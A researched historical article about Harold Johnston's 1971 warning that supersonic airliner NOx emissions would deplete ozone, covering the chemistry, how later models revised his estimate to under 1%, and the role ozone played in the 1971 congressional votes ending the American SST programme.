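# The 1970s warning that supersonic airliners would damage the ozone layer

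## What was the ozone warning, and what was it based on?

In 1971 Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic transports (SSTs), airliners that cruise faster than sound, could destroy a substantial part of the ozone layer. This region of the upper atmosphere shields the Earth's surface from the most damaging ultraviolet light. At the start of that year the United States government was paying for two SST prototypes and expected hundreds of production aircraft to follow. The country never built the fleet, so Johnston's forecast of what it would do to the ozone layer was never tested.

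### The planned fleet and the ozone layer

Plans for the fleet of supersonic transports (SSTs) appear in the Study of Critical Environmental Problems (SCEP), a summer study that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sponsored in 1970. Martin (1979) reprints the relevant appendix in *The Bias of Science*. The Federal Aviation Administration suggested that 500 SSTs would be flying between 1985 and 1990. Of these, 334 would be American, with four General Electric engines each, and 166 would be foreign, with the equivalent of two such engines each. The American design was to cruise at 2.7 times the speed of sound, about 20 km up, and each aircraft in the fleet would spend almost seven hours a day at such heights.

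That altitude lies in the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above roughly 10 to 15 km. Ozone there absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, so temperature rises with height. Warm air lying over cold air resists vertical mixing, so exhaust released at 20 km can stay for a year or more. The ozone column, meaning all the ozone above a point on the ground, would be only about 3 mm thick at sea-level pressure and 0 °C, but it absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet light at wavelengths below about 300 nanometres.

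### How nitrogen oxides destroy ozone

Sunlight makes ozone in two steps. Ultraviolet light with a wavelength below 242 nanometres splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms, and each atom then joins another oxygen molecule:

O₂ + ultraviolet light → O + O

O + O₂ → O₃

Ozone also absorbs light and breaks apart, but this usually costs nothing, because the loose atom soon meets an oxygen molecule and forms ozone again. A real loss occurs when the loose atom meets an ozone molecule instead:

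O + O₃ → O₂ + O₂

The physicist Sydney Chapman proposed this scheme in 1930, and around 1950 it still seemed to account for the observed ozone. Johnston (1981), in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy*, describes how it failed. Chapman and his followers had to guess how much far-ultraviolet light the sun gives off. In the 1950s rockets measured that light directly, and new laboratory methods gave better reaction rates. With the improved numbers, the theory predicted far too much ozone. One 1966 calculation gave an ozone column three to four times larger than the real one, so something other than oxygen had to be removing the excess.

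Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, proposed in 1970 that the missing agent was nitrogen oxides, or NOx: nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). Balloon instruments had recently detected nitric acid, and probably nitrogen dioxide, in the stratosphere. Crutzen saw that a pair of reactions could follow:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

As in Chapman's loss reaction, the net effect is that one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom become two oxygen molecules. But the second step also regenerates the nitric oxide, which can then react again. Because of this catalytic cycle, a little NOx can remove a great deal of ozone. About ten parts per billion would be enough to explain the natural balance, and measurements over the following decade supported Crutzen's proposal.

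Aircraft engines also make NOx, because hot air inside them turns some nitrogen and oxygen into nitric oxide. To show how strongly the cycle works, Johnston (1971), in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, defined a ratio ρ, the rate of ozone destruction with NOx present divided by the rate without it:

ρ = 1 + (k₂ × [NO₂]) / (k₁ × [O₃])

Square brackets denote concentrations. The rate coefficient k₁ measures how readily an oxygen atom reacts with ozone, and k₂ how readily it reacts with nitrogen dioxide. At 220 kelvin (−53 °C), a typical stratospheric temperature, k₂ is about 4,600 times k₁, so one molecule of nitrogen dioxide for every 4,600 of ozone doubles the rate of destruction. The amount of ozone falls by a smaller factor, because most of the loose oxygen atoms come from ozone and become scarcer as ozone does. Johnston expected the amount of ozone to fall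 roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of ρ, so a fourfold increase in the rate of destruction would halve it.

### From water vapour to nitrogen oxides

The first concern about SSTs and ozone was the water vapour in their exhaust. Between 1966 and 1971, the working explanation for the missing ozone loss was a different catalytic cycle, driven by fragments of water molecules. It required two reactions to run at speeds that nobody had measured. If this explanation was right, the exhaust mattered, because a large fleet would add about 10% to the water vapour in the stratosphere. In December 1970, Halstead Harrison of Boeing's research laboratory published a calculation that the added water would reduce the ozone column by 3.8%. SCEP had also considered NOx, but judged it much less significant than water and concluded that it "may be neglected".

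Water vapour was still the main subject when a Department of Commerce panel on the environmental effects of SSTs met in Boulder, Colorado, on 18 and 19 March 1971. Nobody there mentioned Crutzen's paper, according to Johnston's history in the NASA volume *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft* (Johnston, Prather and Watson, 1991). Joe Park and Julius London, who had come to speak about water vapour, added a calculation for NOx as an afterthought. They assumed the fleet would raise NOx about fivefold where it was most concentrated, and found an ozone loss of only 1.8%.

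Johnston then moved that nitrogen oxides "be regarded as potentially an important variable" in stratospheric chemistry, according to his 1981 account, and the panel voted the motion down. His 1991 account gives a stronger motion, that the effect of nitrogen oxides on ozone "may not be neglected", and adds that it lost heavily. The exact terms are uncertain because the two accounts differ and both are Johnston's own recollections. A. A. Westenberg had also presented calculations at the meeting that supported Johnston, showing a large effect of NOx on ozone.

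Johnston traced the error in Park and London's estimate to the reaction in which two molecules of nitric oxide combine with oxygen to make nitrogen dioxide. He recalled in *Harold Johnston Festschrift* (2001) that he had measured the reaction's speed as a young researcher and afterwards used it to calibrate each new apparatus. Park and London had entered a rate coefficient 10,000 times too large. As a result, nitric oxide in their model rapidly became nitrogen dioxide, which sunlight split, releasing oxygen atoms that formed ozone. The model therefore showed nitric oxide producing ozone instead of destroying it.

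With the right value, the same calculation gave a loss of 49%. Somorjai (2016), in *Harold S. Johnston*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, writes that Johnston reached a figure of about 50% on the back of an envelope during the meeting. The 49% also relied on a new laboratory result, reported shortly after the meeting, in which the key water reaction hardly ran. That result removed the basis of the water-vapour theory in mid-1971, but experiments later in the decade showed that the result was badly wrong. Like the 1.8% it replaced, the 49% applied to the fivefold increase in NOx that Park and London had assumed for heavy traffic, but they expected the fleet to increase NOx worldwide by no more than a factor of about two.

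### The emissions sum

Johnston completed a long technical report in June 1971 and published a shorter version in the journal *Science* in August. He needed first of all to know how much NOx the fleet would emit. At Boulder the aircraft experts had put its fuel consumption at 77 billion kg a year. The other quantity is the emission index, the grams of NOx that an engine gives off for each kilogram of fuel. Johnston used 15 grams, weighed as NO:

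77 billion kg of fuel × 15 g of NO per kg = about 1.16 million tonnes of NO a year

A nitrogen dioxide molecule weighs 46 atomic mass units and a nitric oxide molecule weighs 30, so the same number of molecules, counted as NO₂, comes to about 1.8 million tonnes a year.

The 15 grams was roughly a third of the 42 grams that General Electric's engineers had calculated for their own engine. There were good reasons to reduce the figure, since the company had advised SCEP that true emissions were probably no more than a half to a third of its calculation, and a few earlier comparisons had come out at 10 to 15% of the calculated values. Johnston based his reduction on existing jet engines. After he had finished, the combustion engineer R. F. Sawyer told him that those engines were too different to be a guide, that nobody had published measurements for an SST engine at cruise, and that he expected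 about 10 grams. Other people gave Johnston estimates ranging from a seventh of his figure to more than four times it. He printed all this in an appendix.

The fuel figure of 77 billion kg a year was probably somewhat high. It equals what 500 four-engined aircraft would burn if they flew seven hours every day and each engine used the planned 33,000 pounds an hour. The mixed fleet described in SCEP would have used about a sixth less.

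### Where the exhaust would go

How much NOx builds up in the stratosphere depends on how long it stays there. Johnston adopted SCEP's residence time of two years at 20 km, which implies a steady total of about 3.6 million tonnes. Published estimates ranged from one to five years. Brian Martin, who worked on the same problem and later criticised Johnston's paper, thought any figure from one to two years was easy to defend in 1971 and that 18 months was perhaps the most likely.

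About 0.7 million tonnes of nitrogen dioxide would provide one molecule for every 4,600 of ozone, enough to double the natural oxygen loss. Johnston estimated that 500 four-engined aircraft would emit that much in five months. He called this an "ultra-simple model" because it ignored the NOx already in the stratosphere and the height at which the new NOx would settle.

Nobody in 1971 could calculate how the exhaust would rise and sink. Johnston instead assumed six possible outcomes. In each, the two-year load spread evenly around the world, but within a horizontal band of a different thickness. He added it to a natural background of NOx and computed the ozone that would remain at each height once production and loss came back into balance. He then repeated the exercise with ten times as much NOx. SCEP had used that factor to allow for the build-up of exhaust over busy regions such as the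 North Atlantic. These are his results for the background that he chose as standard:

| Height of the band containing the added NOx | Loss of ozone column, worldwide load | Loss of ozone column, ten times the load |
|---|---|---|
| 20–21 km | 3% | 3% |
| 19–23 km | 12% | 14% |
| 18–25 km | 19% | 28% |
| 17–27 km | 23% | 42% |
| 16–29 km | 21% | 48% |
| 15–31 km | 20% | 50% |

Exhaust confined to a layer one kilometre thick can destroy only the ozone in that layer, so the loss in the first row is no greater with a tenfold dose. Thicker layers reach the heights where ozone is densest, about 26 km in this model. Beyond a certain thickness, the ordinary dose becomes too dilute for the loss to keep growing. Johnston tried ten other natural backgrounds, and the results changed by only a few percentage points.

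The calculated global loss was 3 to 23%, which Johnston and colleagues summarise in their history as 13% plus or minus 10. The plus or minus is half the distance between the lowest and highest results. It has no stated probability and leaves out the uncertainty about engines, fleet size and chemistry. The local loss under the flight corridors could reach about 50%.

According to the abstract of the *Science* paper, the projected increase in nitrogen oxides could reduce the ozone shield "by about a factor of 2". In the table, half is the local loss in the worst of the six bands, and no worldwide loss exceeds 23%, but a reader would naturally take the phrase to mean half the world's ozone. The body of the long report distinguishes the global case, with about three-quarters of the ozone left, from the local one, with about half left, but the report's conclusions do not make this distinction.

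Martin pointed out that the 50% was the most extreme of the eight results printed in *Science*. He also objected that most of the bands reach further above the cruising height than below it, into air where NOx does more damage. His other objection was that SCEP had meant its factor of ten to account for the local concentration of exhaust, but Johnston applied it to bands where the exhaust was already concentrated. Johnston replied that he had in mind a pattern of air movement that carried more of the gas upwards. Martin accepted that this was possible, and held that most scientists push their arguments in such ways without being wrong.

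His criticism weakens the headline more than the main finding. Even the lowest result, 3%, was close to the water-vapour loss that the Boulder panel had thought worth a meeting. Johnston wrote that he was not asserting that SSTs would "reduce the ozone shield by some precise factor". The loss might be smaller, he noted, if reactions turned NOx into relatively inert nitric acid faster than anyone then knew, if the engines ran cleaner, or if the fleet was smaller. It might be larger because a worldwide layer of NOx at 20 km could stop fresh ozone from diffusing down to the air below. Thirty years later Johnston said the paper had proved that NOx and vertical mixing were important variables and that SCEP was wrong to dismiss NOx, and both conclusions do follow from the calculation.

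### The harms that people claimed

Johnston's report has only two paragraphs on what thinner ozone would do to living things, and he began them by admitting that the subject was "quite outside my field of competence". He cited experiments on rabbits, done for the design of astronauts' helmets, that measured how much ultraviolet light causes eye damage and temporary "snow blindness". He also cited work in which plants from sea level soon died under ultraviolet light of 280 to 315 nanometres, while alpine plants survived. Elsewhere in the report he called the radiation that ozone blocks "blinding and lethal". He did not say how many people or animals would be harmed, and he asked biologists to work out the effects of various reductions in ozone.

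The best-known number came from James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona. He told a House hearing in March 1971 that ozone damage from SSTs could lead to 10,000 additional cases of skin cancer, as David Kurlander recounts in an article for the website Cafe. McDonald testified about three months before Johnston finished his report, so he cannot have based the figure on it.

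Supporters of the aircraft thought its opponents were scaremongering. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), a case history of the political fight, opens by quoting a defender of the programme, who attacked prominent scientists for lending their names to "far-fetched and hypothetical possibilities". The speaker compared their methods with those of earlier campaigns against the hydrogen bomb and a dam on the Colorado River. This criticism was aimed at opposition to SSTs in general, and opponents raised ozone only late in the debate.

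A draft of Johnston's work leaked to the press before he had published it and caused an uproar, according to LitCharts' *Merchants of Doubt*, a study guide to the book of that name by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In 1974, Time's *Environment Pre Mortem on the SST* described a new computer model of 500 SSTs and warned that without the protection of ozone, people would run "a much higher risk of going blind" and of getting skin cancer. The cancer claim had some support in McDonald's estimate. For blindness, Johnston's report cited the rabbit experiments but included no calculation of how much more ultraviolet light a human eye would receive with 3, 23 or even 50% less ozone.

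## How well has the predicted ozone loss held up?

The size of Johnston's predicted loss, 3 to 23% of the world's ozone, has not held up well. A calculation published in 2023, for a fleet that would emit almost exactly as much NOx as his, gives a loss of 0.74%. Between the two calculations, estimates were close to the middle of his range in the mid-1970s, changed to a gain of ozone at the end of that decade, and returned to about their 1974 level by 1988.

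### The government's own study

In the autumn of 1971 Congress told the Department of Transportation to determine the effects of large-scale flight in the stratosphere by the end of 1974. The department's Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP) had to start with basic measurements. According to Johnston and colleagues, its scientists used balloons, aircraft, satellites and ground stations to record how nitric oxide, nitrogen dioxide, nitric acid and oxygen atoms vary with height, in many cases for the first time. They measured reaction rates in the laboratory and built the first serious models that simulated both chemistry and air movement over time. CIAP also paid for work on sulphur particles from jet fuel and on the environmental and economic costs of losing ozone.

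Johnston had to assume how the exhaust would spread. A CIAP-supported group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) calculated it, using his figures for fuel and emission index and simulating the release of exhaust in a narrow corridor in the Northern Hemisphere. The group calculated an ozone loss of 12% worldwide, close to Johnston's central estimate of 13%, and 25% in the worst-affected place, half his worst local figure. *Time* reported in 1974 that MIT's evidence showed the "fears of '71 are justified in '74". By late 1975 more than a dozen groups had made estimates, and *Physics Today*, a magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that their results agreed within a factor of about two.

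This agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. The groups differed in many of their assumptions, but they used much the same measured reaction rates, which CIAP had compiled into a database for modellers. An error in those rates would skew all the results in the same direction.

In October 1972 a National Academy of Sciences panel judged Johnston's conclusions credible, according to Science News' *SST and the Ozone Layer* (1972). The Academy later reviewed CIAP in the National Research Council's *Environmental impact of stratospheric flight* (1975). Kinnison and Wuebbles, in *Future Aircraft and Potential Effects on Stratospheric Ozone and Climate*, summarise the CIAP and Academy work as finding that aircraft emissions, mainly NOx, could affect ozone worldwide.

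CIAP recommended that manufacturers redesign their engines to cut NOx emissions by a factor of 60. Critics later disputed how the programme had presented its findings. According to LitCharts, the full report found that SSTs would significantly deplete the ozone layer, but its executive summary said only that improved future SSTs would pose no ozone problem. Both statements can be true, since a fleet with engines 60 times cleaner would do little harm. But the summary left out the effect of a large fleet with ordinary engines.

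It would also have made the remedy sound easier than it was. General Electric had calculated 42 grams per kilogram of fuel for its engine. A 60-fold cut would leave 0.7 grams, but in 1988 an engineering forecast still put the lowest theoretical value at about 5. If LitCharts describes the summary correctly, the charge of concealment therefore has some force against it, but not against the programme as a whole. CIAP published its large-fleet findings, though in a long report. Johnston's review of it, *The Effects of Stratospheric Pollution by Aircraft*, lists 134 pages of main text and 674 of appendixes.

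### How the loss became a gain

Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California kept the clearest record of what happened next. They took one imaginary injection of NOx and recalculated its effect each time the chemistry changed. It corresponded to 77 billion kg of fuel a year at 20 grams of NO per kilogram, a third more NOx than Johnston's fleet. Their model was one-dimensional, meaning that it represented the average atmosphere by height alone. For an injection at 20 km it gave these results:

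| Date of calculation | Change in the ozone column |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
| 1977 to mid-1980 | gain |
| 1981 | about 5% loss |
| 1988 | loss about the same as in 1974 |

Up to 1981 the Livermore group left the model's air movements unchanged, so the swings came from the chemistry and the treatment of sunlight.

A gain in ozone was possible because NOx can make ozone as well as destroy it. In smog, methane and other gases break down and form hydroperoxyl radicals (HO₂). Each radical passes an oxygen atom to nitric oxide, making nitrogen dioxide, which yields ozone in sunlight. In 1974 Johnston and a co-worker calculated that production and destruction balance at about 13 km. Extra NOx adds ozone below that height and removes it above. Exhaust from an aircraft at 20 km spreads both up and down, so its total effect on ozone depends on the height at which the two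 processes balance.

Between 1976 and 1978, laboratories used better methods to remeasure several reactions, especially those of HO₂ and the related hydroxyl radical (OH). Most of the new rates reduced the calculated loss. Together they moved the crossover between ozone production and ozone destruction above 20 km, and in the calculations more ozone was now made below that height than destroyed above it.

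Johnston pointed out that the 1979 models predicted far more nitric acid than instruments had measured in the stratosphere. Nitric acid forms when hydroxyl combines with nitrogen dioxide, so the models probably contained too much hydroxyl. In the summer and autumn of 1980, four research groups, including Johnston's, reported new rates for the reactions of hydroxyl with nitric acid, hydrogen peroxide and peroxynitric acid (HOONO₂). All three reactions use up hydroxyl, and they ran much faster than chemists had thought. With less hydroxyl in the models, more of the added nitrogen stayed in the form that destroys ozone. The crossover returned to between 12 and 14 km, and the models again predicted a loss of ozone.

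Few natural events tested the predicted total ozone loss. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun created a large amount of NOx over the polar regions, and a satellite recorded a conspicuous drop in ozone between 35 and 50 km that lasted many days. A 1980 model reproduced the drop fairly well, which supports the idea that the NOx cycle destroys ozone, but at heights far above any airliner.

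The nuclear tests of 1961 and 1962 were a closer comparison, because they put a roughly known amount of NOx into the lower stratosphere. Two Livermore scientists calculated that ozone should have fallen by 4% in 1963 and still been 1% low in about 1968. Natural variation in the long ozone record from Arosa, Switzerland, is so large that Johnston thought the record could neither prove nor disprove such a dip. Martin compared Johnston's 1971 paper with an opposing 1973 paper by P. Goldsmith and colleagues about the same tests, and found that each relied on technical assumptions that favoured its own conclusion.

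### From 15% to a fraction of 1%

By 1990 NASA was studying a new supersonic airliner, the High Speed Civil Transport, and asked Johnston to review the ozone problem. He estimated that a commercially viable fleet cruising at about 20 km with engines of that date would reduce ozone by about 15%. At about 40 grams of NO per kilogram of fuel, the fleet would have emitted some 4.3 million tonnes of NOx a year (measured as NO₂), more than twice his 1971 figure of 1.8 million tonnes. For the 1971 emissions, a newer Livermore model that included latitude as well as height gave an ozone loss of 7.6% for flights between 18 and 21 km.

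Even that number depended on how quickly the model mixed the air. A second set of mixing rates, which the model's author considered equally plausible, gave 3.3%. For flights between 15 and 18 km, the two sets gave losses of 0.7% and 0.01%. Johnston preferred the rates that produced the larger losses because they better matched the spread of radioactive carbon from the nuclear tests, though still not very closely. He wrote that no model was good enough to show at what altitude between 14 and 19 km an aircraft might safely emit large amounts of NOx.

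The 1990 models also left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, whose importance had become clear from the Antarctic ozone hole. Johnston could not tell whether including them would raise or lower the ozone loss from aircraft. These reactions can lower the loss by turning NOx into inert nitric acid, or raise it by releasing active chlorine, which attacks ozone.

Estimates were far lower by 1999, when NASA and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) both published assessments. In one NASA scenario, seven models gave an average ozone loss of 0.17%, according to van 't Hoff, Hauglustaine and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assessment of the atmospheric and radiative effects of supersonic transport aircraft*. Individual results ranged from a 0.6% loss to a 0.23% gain.

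Much of this fall came from assuming cleaner engines. The baseline fleet of 500 aircraft had an emission index of only 5 grams of NOx, weighed as NO₂, per kilogram of fuel. It would have emitted about 0.24 million tonnes of NOx a year, roughly an eighteenth of the amount used for Johnston's 15% estimate.

The estimates also fell for a similar quantity of NOx. In 1989 the Livermore model gave a 2.8% loss for 0.6 million tonnes a year released between 21 and 24 km. In *Potential Impacts of Supersonic Aircraft Emissions on Ozone* (2021), Zhang, Wuebbles and colleagues put the 1999 fleets into a modern three-dimensional model and found a 0.4% loss with an emission index of 15 grams, or about 0.7 million tonnes a year. Their aircraft flew lower, between 17 and 20 km, which explains some of the difference.

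Particle reactions probably explain much of the rest. In the model that Zhang and colleagues used, only about 15% of the reactive nitrogen near cruising height is NOx, and the rest is in less active forms such as nitric acid. Field campaigns in the 1990s also showed much more clearly which cycles destroy ozone below 20 km, according to the National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998). At many of those heights, hydrogen radicals cause most of the ozone loss. Extra NOx ties up some of these radicals, which offsets part of the loss that the NOx itself causes. The exact share due to particles is hard to separate because the newer models also changed the air movements and many reaction rates.

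Even with the effect of particles included, supersonic aircraft are predicted to damage the ozone layer. For flights at 19 km, the IPCC's *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* found that the predicted loss was most sensitive to emissions of NOx, water vapour and sulphur oxides. When engines emit little NOx, the rest of the exhaust matters more. Sulphur, for example, forms particles that speed up ozone loss. Eastham, Fritz and colleagues (2022) calculated that sulphur-free fuel would halve the ozone loss from a fleet flying at Mach 1.6.

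### What recent designs would do

Recent studies cover very different aircraft, and the table gives the ozone loss for six fleets. The NOx totals for the three fleets of van 't Hoff and colleagues are calculated from their reported fuel use and emission indices, and the ozone losses for these fleets are averages of four models. The last fleet, designed at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has about 6,800 aircraft with 55 seats each.

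| Fleet | Cruising height | NOx per year (million tonnes) | Ozone loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastham and colleagues, Mach 1.6 | 15–17 km | 0.17 | 0.046% |
| Eastham and colleagues, Mach 2.2 | 18–20 km | 0.28 | 0.77% |
| van 't Hoff and colleagues, 501 aircraft, Mach 2 | 16.5–19.6 km | 0.8 | 0.3% |
| The same fleet with a third of the NOx | 16.5–19.6 km | 0.27 | 0.1% |
| van 't Hoff and colleagues, Mach 1.6, low NOx | 13.1–16.7 km | 0.18 | near zero |
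| Georgia Tech, Mach 2.2 | 17–21 km | 1.78 | 0.74% |

Ozone loss depends strongly on how high the aircraft fly. In the study by Eastham and colleagues, the faster, higher-flying fleet emits 1.7 times as much NOx as the slower one but destroys 17 times as much ozone, or about ten times as much per tonne of NOx. In the 1989 Livermore model, moving the same emissions from 15–18 km up to 18–21 km multiplied the loss by 11.

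The loss also rises with NOx, but not proportionally. When van 't Hoff and colleagues tripled the emissions of their Mach 2 fleet, stratospheric ozone loss grew by a factor of 2.4 in one model and 7.4 in another. The model with the largest increase was the only one of the four in which temperatures could respond to the changed chemistry.

### Johnston's fleet and its nearest modern match

The Georgia Tech fleet would emit 1.78 million tonnes of NOx a year, against about 1.8 million in Johnston's calculation. It would burn nearly 60% more fuel than his fleet, but its engines would emit about a third less NOx per kilogram of fuel. The ozone loss of 0.74% is less than a seventeenth of his central estimate of 13%, and about a quarter of the 3% at the bottom of his range.

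The two calculations make different assumptions about the exhaust and the atmosphere. Johnston placed the exhaust around 20 km and in most of his cases let it spread further up than down, whereas the Georgia Tech aircraft fly mostly between 17 and 21 km. He distributed it evenly around the world, but about 86% of the Georgia Tech emissions are in the Northern Hemisphere. The Georgia Tech calculation also uses the atmosphere expected in 2035, which has more methane than in 1971 and contains chlorine from industrial gases.

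Flight routes and methane levels cannot explain a gap this large. In the 1989 Livermore runs, emissions at northern mid-latitudes caused an ozone loss of 7.6%, and the same emissions spread over the globe caused a loss of 7.2%. Doubling atmospheric methane reduced the loss from aircraft by between a tenth and a third.

Most of the gap probably comes from how much active NOx builds up. Johnston assumed that the stratosphere would hold two years' worth of exhaust, all of it as NOx. In the study by van 't Hoff and colleagues, the Mach 2 fleet with the higher emissions releases about 0.8 million tonnes of NOx a year but raises the amount in the stratosphere by only 0.14 million tonnes. That is about two months' worth, a twelfth of what Johnston assumed. Some exhaust leaves the stratosphere sooner than he supposed, and much of the rest turns into nitric acid, a possibility he had raised in 1971.

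The modern figure is not settled either. Eastham and colleagues' Mach 2.2 fleet destroys slightly more ozone than the Georgia Tech fleet while emitting less than a sixth as much NOx. If the loss grew in proportion to emissions, 1.8 million tonnes of NOx from Eastham's aircraft would destroy about 5% of the world's ozone, which is within Johnston's range. Van 't Hoff and colleagues suggest that Eastham's fleet does more damage because more of its traffic is at low latitudes, where ozone is more sensitive. That can explain only part of the difference, since the Georgia Tech fleet burns over a third of its fuel in the northern tropics.

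A loss below 1% is still the better supported estimate. The results of van 't Hoff and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues both imply an ozone loss of roughly 0.5% for each million tonnes of NOx, close to the Georgia Tech figure. The choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the higher estimate from Eastham and colleagues, because one of the four models that van 't Hoff and colleagues ran was a version of the same model.

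The mechanism behind Johnston's warning has held up. In the calculation for the Georgia Tech fleet, the NOx cycle causes more than 70% of natural ozone destruction between 28 and 32 km, and the aircraft do most of their damage at about that height by strengthening that cycle. The prediction of ozone loss has also held up for large fleets that cruise near 20 km. Since 1980, the main estimates for such fleets have all been losses, although a few individual models have given no change or a small gain.

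## Did ozone fears stop the American SST and limit Concorde?

Johnston's warning came too late to stop the American SST. Congress ended funding for the prototypes in March 1971, and *Science* published his paper on 6 August. Congress had heard earlier claims that water vapour from SSTs would damage the ozone layer, but it ended the funding mainly because of cost, noise and competing demands on the budget. Concorde's fleet stayed at 14 mainly because the aircraft was too expensive to fly. The fear of ozone loss affected research and environmental law more than it affected either aircraft.

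### The votes of 1970 and 1971

President Kennedy committed the government to an SST in 1963, and by 1971 it had spent nearly a billion dollars on development. Congress approved the money by wide margins until the end of 1969. The table lists the later votes alongside the main events in the ozone debate.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1970 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposes a rule against sonic booms from civil aircraft |
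| May 1970 | Russell Train testifies that water vapour from SSTs could destroy ozone |
| May 1970 | The House approves SST funds, 176–172 |
| 3 December 1970 | The Senate votes against SST funds, 52–41 |
| December 1970 | Halstead Harrison publishes his estimate of a 3.8% ozone loss from water vapour |
| March 1971 | James McDonald testifies on skin cancer |
| 18 March 1971 | The House votes to end funding, 215–204, and the Boulder meeting opens |
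| 24 March 1971 | The Senate refuses to restore the funds, 51–46 |
| May 1971 | The House reverses its decision |
| 19 May 1971 | The Senate strikes out the revived funds, 58–37 |
| 29 July 1971 | The House agrees to funds for closing the programme, 307–99 |
| 6 August 1971 | *Science* publishes Johnston's paper |

*The Supersonic Transport* gives the 1970 vote counts, and HistoryLink gives the date of that year's Senate vote. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reported a first House count of 218 to 204 on 18 March 1971, followed by 215 to 204 on a roll call. The League of Conservation Voters' *SST I* (1971) gives the first count as 217 to 204. Voteview lists the later counts in *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23*, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 54* and *92nd Congress > House > Vote 144*.

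The House voted on the first day of the Boulder meeting, and the Senate voted five days after it closed. Both votes took place before Johnston had written his report, so concern about nitrogen oxides cannot explain the March decision.

Congress had already heard that water vapour from supersonic airliners might damage the ozone layer. Russell Train, who chaired the Council on Environmental Quality, which advises the President, criticised his own administration's project before a committee under Senator William Proxmire, the aircraft's leading opponent in the Senate. Train said that 500 American SSTs and Concordes could, over some years, raise the water content of the air at their cruising height by 50 to 100%, which might warm the Earth's surface and destroy part of the ozone. According to *The Supersonic Transport*, an aide to Proxmire thought the testimony gave a "stamp of seriousness"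 to fears that people had dismissed as far-fetched.

McDonald went further by converting an ozone loss into a number of patients: 10,000 additional skin cancers. His estimate was easy to attack because he also investigated reports of unidentified flying objects, which a congressman used to ridicule him at the hearing.

### Could ozone have tipped the vote?

The narrow margins are the best reason to think ozone fears mattered. If six representatives had changed sides on the House roll call, or three senators on 24 March, the aircraft's supporters would have won that vote. Ozone fears could therefore have decided the outcome even if they mattered little to most members.

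Ozone also raised a problem that flight restrictions could not solve. In 1969 the administration promised that SSTs would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States, which answered the main objection of people who would have lived under the routes. But exhaust would spread around the world even from flights over the ocean. President Nixon evidently saw a need to reassure Congress about the environment. In his May 1971 *Statement About House Approval Funds for the Supersonic Transport Program* (American Presidency Project), he repeated a pledge that production would not begin "until all environmental concerns have been thoroughly satisfied".

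But when a vote is close, any of the objections could equally have decided it. The Senate majority against the aircraft also fell from 11 votes in December 1970 to five in March 1971, even as the claims about ozone became more specific. New members do not explain the drop, since Time's *How the SST Died* reported that seven of the 11 new senators opposed the aircraft, the same margin as among their predecessors. Nixon's lobbying may have hidden some effect of the ozone claims, since he telephoned one wavering Republican and wrote to another.

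The House went from a majority of four in favour of the aircraft to a majority of 11 against it. Concerns about ozone may have contributed to that shift, as may a year of campaigning on several other issues, most of which had troubled the programme for much longer.

### Cost, noise and competing priorities

Sonic boom was the oldest of these problems. Engineers measure a boom by the sudden rise in air pressure at the ground, in pounds per square foot (psf). Kennedy's 1963 proposal set a limit of 1.5 psf during cruise and compared 2.5 psf to thunder or an explosion at close range. By 1969 the design had more than doubled in weight, to 750,000 pounds, and its expected boom had grown to 2 psf at cruise and 3.5 psf while accelerating.

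The FAA knew from a 1964 test how people might react to sonic booms. For five months it had subjected the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day, averaging only 1.3 psf. More than 15,000 people complained, and just 73% of those polled thought they could learn to live with such booms. William Shurcliff, a physicist, founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967, three years before Train's testimony. *The Supersonic Transport* gives him the most credit for keeping SSTs from flying over the United States.

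Airport noise was a separate objection. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a confidential review of the programme for Nixon, testified that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets. His panel had recommended in 1969 that the government end the contracts. In a second review that year, senior officials concluded that a very high percentage of people would find the sonic boom intolerable, and doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. They mentioned water vapour only as a possible danger to the upper atmosphere and weather.

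Opponents also attacked the cost. Fifteen prominent economists, including Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith, published statements against government funding for the SST. Laurence Moss, an engineer, told Congress that an SST would burn about twice as much fuel per seat-mile as a Boeing 747, and that 500 of them would use almost as much fuel as all the motor vehicles in the country. His fleet total was probably too high, since it was about two and a half times the 77 billion kg a year that aircraft experts gave at Boulder.

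Boeing had lost confidence in the aircraft. In late 1969 the Department of Transportation told the company to make it 12 decibels quieter, which required heavier engines and a heavier wing. The redesigned aircraft would have weighed 100,000 pounds more than a 747, carried two-thirds as many passengers and cost twice as much to buy. Boeing told the department that it no longer planned to put the aircraft into production. Even if Congress had paid for the two prototypes, a fleet of 500 would still have needed a manufacturer willing to build it.

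Two accounts with no obvious reason to play down ozone agree that it was a secondary factor in ending the American SST programme. *The Supersonic Transport* praises the scientists who campaigned against the aircraft, but concludes that Congress withdrew its support "mainly on priorities grounds". Johnston, who could have claimed some credit for stopping the programme, wrote in his history with colleagues that the debate was mainly about economics, national priorities and sonic boom, and that ozone entered it late.

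### The attempts to revive the programme

Johnston's own work could have had more influence on the Senate vote of 19 May 1971, because some senators may have known of his leaked draft by then. The majority against the aircraft was 21, up from five in March.

That growth is weak evidence of his influence, because the project's situation had changed too. According to The Harvard Crimson's *House Votes Down SST, 218-204*, the House voted in March to stop federal funding on the 30th of that month. By mid-May senators were deciding whether to restart a programme that had been closing down for seven weeks, which was harder to justify than continuing one. The margin was 21, so the aircraft's supporters would have needed to win over 11 opponents. Johnston's draft may have strengthened the opposition, but the Senate had already rejected the aircraft twice without it.

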